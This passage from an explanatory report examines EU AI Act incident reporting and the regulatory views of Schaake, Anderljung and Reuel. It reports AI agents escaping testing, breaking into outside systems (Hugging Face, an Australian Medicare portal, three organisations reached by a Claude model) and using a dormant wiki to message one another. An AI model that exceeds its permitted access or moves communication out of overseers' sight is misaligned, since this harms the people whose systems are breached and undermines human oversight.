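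The argument for the research exemption is that a company might run fewer experiments if it had to report every failed one. This argument is much weaker once a test has harmed someone outside the company. Küsters compares the situation with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. He wants the Commission to clarify, in the code or in guidance, how companies should report incidents that occur during testing before release.

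### The German wiki and RubyGems

Two other OpenAI incidents caused less damage and raise the question of how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. In one, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so, as The Next Web pointed out, the code sets no obvious deadline for such a case.

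Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, but neither article settles the matter.

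Hennis argues that the code already described a way to catch the wiki incident, because Measure 3.5 suggests monitoring public forums for signs of how people use a model. But forum monitoring is one of several methods the measure suggests, and the measure concerns models after release. Commitment 9 requires companies to consider the same methods when looking for incidents, but not to use all of them.

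The other incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers alleged in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report.

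OpenAI probably had nothing to report if its version is right, since neither the Act nor the code requires companies to report harmless misbehaviour. Even if the researchers are right, the attempt would be a near miss unless it succeeded. Euractiv infers from these cases that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That reading is defensible on the text of Article 3(49).

As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI has since introduced an internal framework to speed up its incident reporting, which it announced in mid-September along with further cases of misbehaving models.

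### Harm outside the EU

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That delay would far exceed the code's five-day limit if the breach was serious and OpenAI knew early on that its agent was responsible. But the prime minister called the direct effects minor, so OpenAI could argue that the breach was not serious enough to report.

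Neither Commitment 9 nor Article 3(49) limits serious incidents to harm inside the EU, apart from breaches of EU fundamental-rights law. This makes practical sense because a model that breaks into a health portal in Australia could do the same in Austria. But the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market, so a provider could argue that purely foreign incidents fall outside the AI Office's remit. Even a prompt report under the code would have gone to EU authorities, not to the Australian government.

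The Commission seems to think location matters at least somewhat. It has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents' break-ins affected any organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### The Commission's inquiries

The questions to Anthropic concern separate incidents in the summer, when one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A formal request carries more weight because the Commission can fine a company that responds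 with incomplete information.

The AI Office's first requests to providers of the most advanced models, in August, had covered similar topics. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that they dealt with security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

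On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expect the research exemption to be an issue, but think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission pursues the companies for that failure, it could penalise them without deciding whether they reported the incidents on time.

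## What Schaake, Anderljung and Reuel have argued about regulating AI

Schaake, Anderljung and Reuel all want outsiders to check AI companies' claims about their products, but for different reasons. Schaake is mainly concerned about the companies' political power, Anderljung about the harm that the most capable models could do, and Reuel about the lack of reliable methods for checking.

### Schaake on companies that do the work of states

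In *The Tech Coup*, Schaake argues that technology companies resisted regulation in the name of innovation and then began to take power from governments. Kolbe-Guyot summarises her argument in *Book Review*. Companies own much of the infrastructure behind digital services, such as undersea cables and data centres. Governments also rely on them for protection against cyberattacks, so a company often knows who is behind an attack before the authorities do. A ministry that outsources a task may lose the knowledge needed to take it back. Citizens cannot hold a company to account when it keeps its systems secret as intellectual property.

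One of Schaake's examples is Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. The company could cripple a military operation by switching the service off, and no democratic body has any say in that decision. She puts much of the blame on elected politicians, who she says have left the industry to regulate itself since the mid-1990s, an "abdication of responsibility".

Schaake applied the argument to AI in a paper for the Dutch Senate, *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat* (2025). She wrote that digitisation almost always means privatisation, so adopting AI gives companies even more power. Independent researchers also struggle to test what the companies claim.

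She had already called this lack of independent checks the biggest problem with AI in an interview with the historian Maarten van Rossem for *AI bedreigt de democratie* (2023). Most democracies forbid discrimination, she pointed out, but people cannot tell whether a system has discriminated against them if they cannot see how it works. She did not count herself among the "alarmists" who fear the end of humanity, but it worried her that outsiders could not verify the alarmists' claims either.

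### Schaake's remedies and her critics

The most far-reaching proposal in *The Tech Coup* is a precautionary principle for new technology. Before releasing new technologies, companies would have to identify those that lack research, and an expert board would decide whether the principle applied. If it did, the product would stay off the market until researchers better understood its possible harms. Academics would have access to test it. Schaake also wants transparency laws to cover companies that carry out government tasks, a ban on trade in commercial spyware, and independent institutions to arbitrate cyber incidents.

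Her Dutch book, *De machtscode* (2026), is a 144-page pamphlet on how Europe and the Netherlands should respond politically to the struggle for power over AI. According to one reader's review on Goodreads, the book's recommendations include testing AI before release, more flexible enforcement and a European set of AI technologies. Two other Goodreads readers found the proposals too vague.

In May 2025, while the experts were finishing the code, Schaake spoke at a Dutch Senate hearing, transcribed in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst* (2025). She expected the EU to regulate much less over the next five years and focus on investment. She partly agreed with this, because rules can correct a market but do little to build European alternatives to American technology. But she objected to weaker enforcement. She said American companies were drawing European law into the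 trade war by telling Washington that EU fines were unfair. In her view, digital sovereignty includes the freedom to enforce laws Europe has already passed.

In a Social Europe column written with Max von Thun, Schaake also counts Europe's "flawed competitiveness obsession" among the threats to its technological future. The AI Omnibus of 2026 fits her forecast in that it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but it did not change the duties of model providers.

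At the same hearing, the legal scholar Reijer Passchier said that, according to some authors, the EU's digital laws can backfire. A large company can hire as many lawyers as it likes and budget for a fine that arrives seven years later, while a start-up has to pay for compliance staff before it builds anything. Passchier still favours regulation, but only if governments also reduce their dependence on the large companies, which is close to Schaake's position. The code partly avoids the problem Passchier raised, because its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and has lighter versions of some rules for small firms.

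Passchier disagrees with Schaake more directly about the word "coup". In Boom's interview *De vloek van Big Tech*, he accepts that there is a coup but adds that neither states nor companies are fully in charge. On Bluesky, Schaake has replied to such doubts by saying that the word now seems like an understatement.

Kolbe-Guyot also doubted the word at first, because technology leaders were courting President Trump, which suggested that they needed the state. Musk's role in cutting US government spending then persuaded her that it was right. Her initial doubt still has some force, since a company that seeks a president's favour is influential but has not replaced the government. She also thinks Schaake sometimes blurs the difference between technologies that are anti-democratic in themselves and companies that behave badly. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a ban suits the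 first problem and oversight of companies suits the second.

### Anderljung on standards for the most capable models

Anderljung's *Frontier AI Regulation* concerns a much smaller group of products. He wrote it with more than twenty co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argue that ordinary product regulation does not suit the most capable models, for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. Once a model is in use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. The abilities can also spread, because others may steal the model or build a similar one.

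If so, a regulator that waits for harm may act too late. The authors therefore want governments to help set safety standards and to require developers to register and report, so that authorities can anticipate new developments. They argue that governments also need a way to make developers comply, which could be anything from a supervisor with enforcement powers to a licence for developing or releasing a model. They call self-regulation an important first step, but not enough.

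They also propose some initial standards: assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring afterwards. The code's safety chapter contains versions of all four. The resemblance doesn't show that the proposal shaped the chapter, since the AI Act itself requires some of the same things and eight other people signed the chapter.

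Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, published a reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer will never be used for harm. He thought strict licensing would therefore restrict powerful models to a few companies and governments, which he considered more dangerous than wide access. He preferred to regulate how people use AI.

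Howard's objection is strong against licensing and is close to Schaake's worry about concentrated power. It is weaker against the reporting duties and outside tests in the code, which do not restrict who may build a model. The code does not require a licence. Regulating use would also have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during OpenAI's testing.

In a later paper, *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), Anderljung and his co-authors argue that developers should not make the main decisions about frontier LLMs alone. They list six conditions for useful outside scrutiny: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. A searching attitude means that evaluators look for unexpected problems instead of working through a checklist. The code's rules for outside evaluators cover most of the list, but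 a searching attitude is hard to write into a rule.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, consider how detailed regulation should be. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might prescribe a particular test. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but take more skill to enforce. *From Principles to Rules* recommends starting with principles, closely supervising how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

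That advice is based on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood, safety methods are immature, and developers are best placed to improve them. It also depends on a capable regulator, because without one a company can interpret a broad principle to suit itself. The code uses both approaches. It sets deadlines in days for reporting an incident, but requires only "appropriate" internal assurance.

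More recently, Chan, Anderljung and colleagues (2025) proposed shared technical systems in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. These would trace an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm. Tracing could have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, when it found the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. But an agent that has escaped from a test may not carry any identification, so other websites would also need ways to refuse agents without it.

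### Reuel on the missing tools

Many of these proposals assume that someone can check whether a company is telling the truth. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, including Anderljung, argue that the technical means to do so often do not exist. They list open problems in areas such as assessing models, giving outsiders access, and verifying claims about data, computing power and models.

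If an outside evaluator tests a model and finds it safe, the public still needs to know that the company released that model and not a later version that behaves differently. The company could prove this by handing over the model's weights, but these are its most valuable secret. A good verification method would confirm the match without revealing the weights. Some cryptographic techniques can do this in principle, but they require a lot of computation for large models.

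Reuel has found problems with the tests as well. In *BetterBench* (2024), she and her colleagues drew up 46 criteria for the design, implementation, documentation and maintenance of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They applied the criteria to 24 widely used benchmarks and found that quality varied greatly. Most did not report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and most were hard to replicate.

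The code's exemption from outside testing for "similarly safe or safer" models depends partly on comparing benchmark scores. Without a measure of random variation, neither the company nor the AI Office can tell whether a small difference in scores is due to chance.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers and compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 183 post-release evaluations, most of them by outsiders. The developers' reporting on matters such as bias and environmental impact was sparse and had declined in some areas, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But only developers could report reliably on where their data came from or what training cost, and they tended to neglect this unless regulation or customers required it. The study shows that outside evaluators cannot replace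 a duty to disclose, though it covers only social impacts and does not show that companies report equally badly on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The main objection to this kind of work is that it can turn political questions into technical ones. Flores Moleón (2026) makes this criticism in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, but of the EU's approach, including the code, rather than of Reuel's papers. Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not settle how much risk is acceptable or who should decide, though better tools would help whoever makes the political decision. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* partly anticipates the objection by presenting technical tools as one of several components of governance.

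### What the drafters asked of the Commission

All three signed the drafters' joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute hosts. Most of the statement lists what the Commission still had to do, because the drafters regarded the code as only one part of a wider system.

They asked for regular reviews of the chapter, for instance every two years, involving independent experts. In very rare cases, the Commission should also be able to make emergency changes that take effect immediately. To keep the number of companies covered small, it could raise the computing threshold, add criteria based on a model's abilities, or give providers a quick way to contest their classification.

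The drafters also thought existing whistleblower protection was too limited. They wanted the AI Office to open an anonymous reporting channel with the same rights as national channels, including deadlines for a response and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. The code could not create such rights because it binds only the companies that sign it.

Their strongest criticism was about staffing. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began a year later. The drafters cited the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it approaches candidates directly, pays technical staff far more than is usual in government, and hires quickly. They also wanted a separate team to follow the latest AI research, because they had seen during the drafting that urgent deadlines left nobody at the AI Office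 free to do it.

### Which dangers come first, and whom to trust

Schaake and Anderljung would probably have chosen different lists of risks. The four risks that every signatory must examine all resemble the examples of dangerous abilities in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which include weapons, cyberattacks, escape from human control and persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals. Only one of the four, manipulation, directly concerns Schaake's main subject, democracy.

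In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act objected in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that the draft had made it entirely voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which was "never the intention" of the deal they had struck. The final chapter tells companies to consider fundamental rights and society as a whole when they look for further systemic risks, but each company still decides whether it has found one.

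Schaake and Anderljung also differ on how much to trust the companies. Anderljung expects developers to invent better safety methods and wants regulators and independent experts to check how they apply them. Schaake trusts the companies less and wants academics, journalists and public authorities to have much more information. Reuel's work suggests that both plans need better tools, because an outsider with full legal access may still be unable to confirm what a company says.

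### Schaake's criticism of self-regulation

In *The Tech Coup*, Schaake harshly criticises companies that supervise themselves. According to Kolbe-Guyot, Schaake regards the oversight boards of Meta, TikTok and X as largely ineffective "ethics washing" and is sceptical of global industry initiatives because they are not binding. A year later, she had helped write a voluntary code that relies heavily on companies' own risk assessments.

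Her position is defensible because a law backs the code. A provider that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under the Act or risk a fine, whereas no law required Meta to set up an oversight board. The code was also written by independent experts, although Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

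The code's contents are harder to reconcile with the book. One of the code's recitals commits signatories to recognise the precautionary principle, especially where scientists cannot yet fully assess a systemic risk. This resembles Schaake's proposal, but she wanted an expert board to decide when the principle applied, whereas the code leaves that to the company. The code also falls well short of the independent scrutiny she had called for, because the company chooses its outside evaluators and the public sees a summary at most.

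A second tension is that the code regulates AI as a specific technology. In *The Tech Coup*, Schaake criticised the EU for this approach, arguing that such rules cannot keep up with rapid advances. Regular updates to the code would reduce the problem.

Schaake told Dutch senators in May 2025 that regulators were no longer equipped to match the power of technology companies. If that is also true of the AI Office, the code could work much like the self-regulation she criticised, even though it is backed by law.
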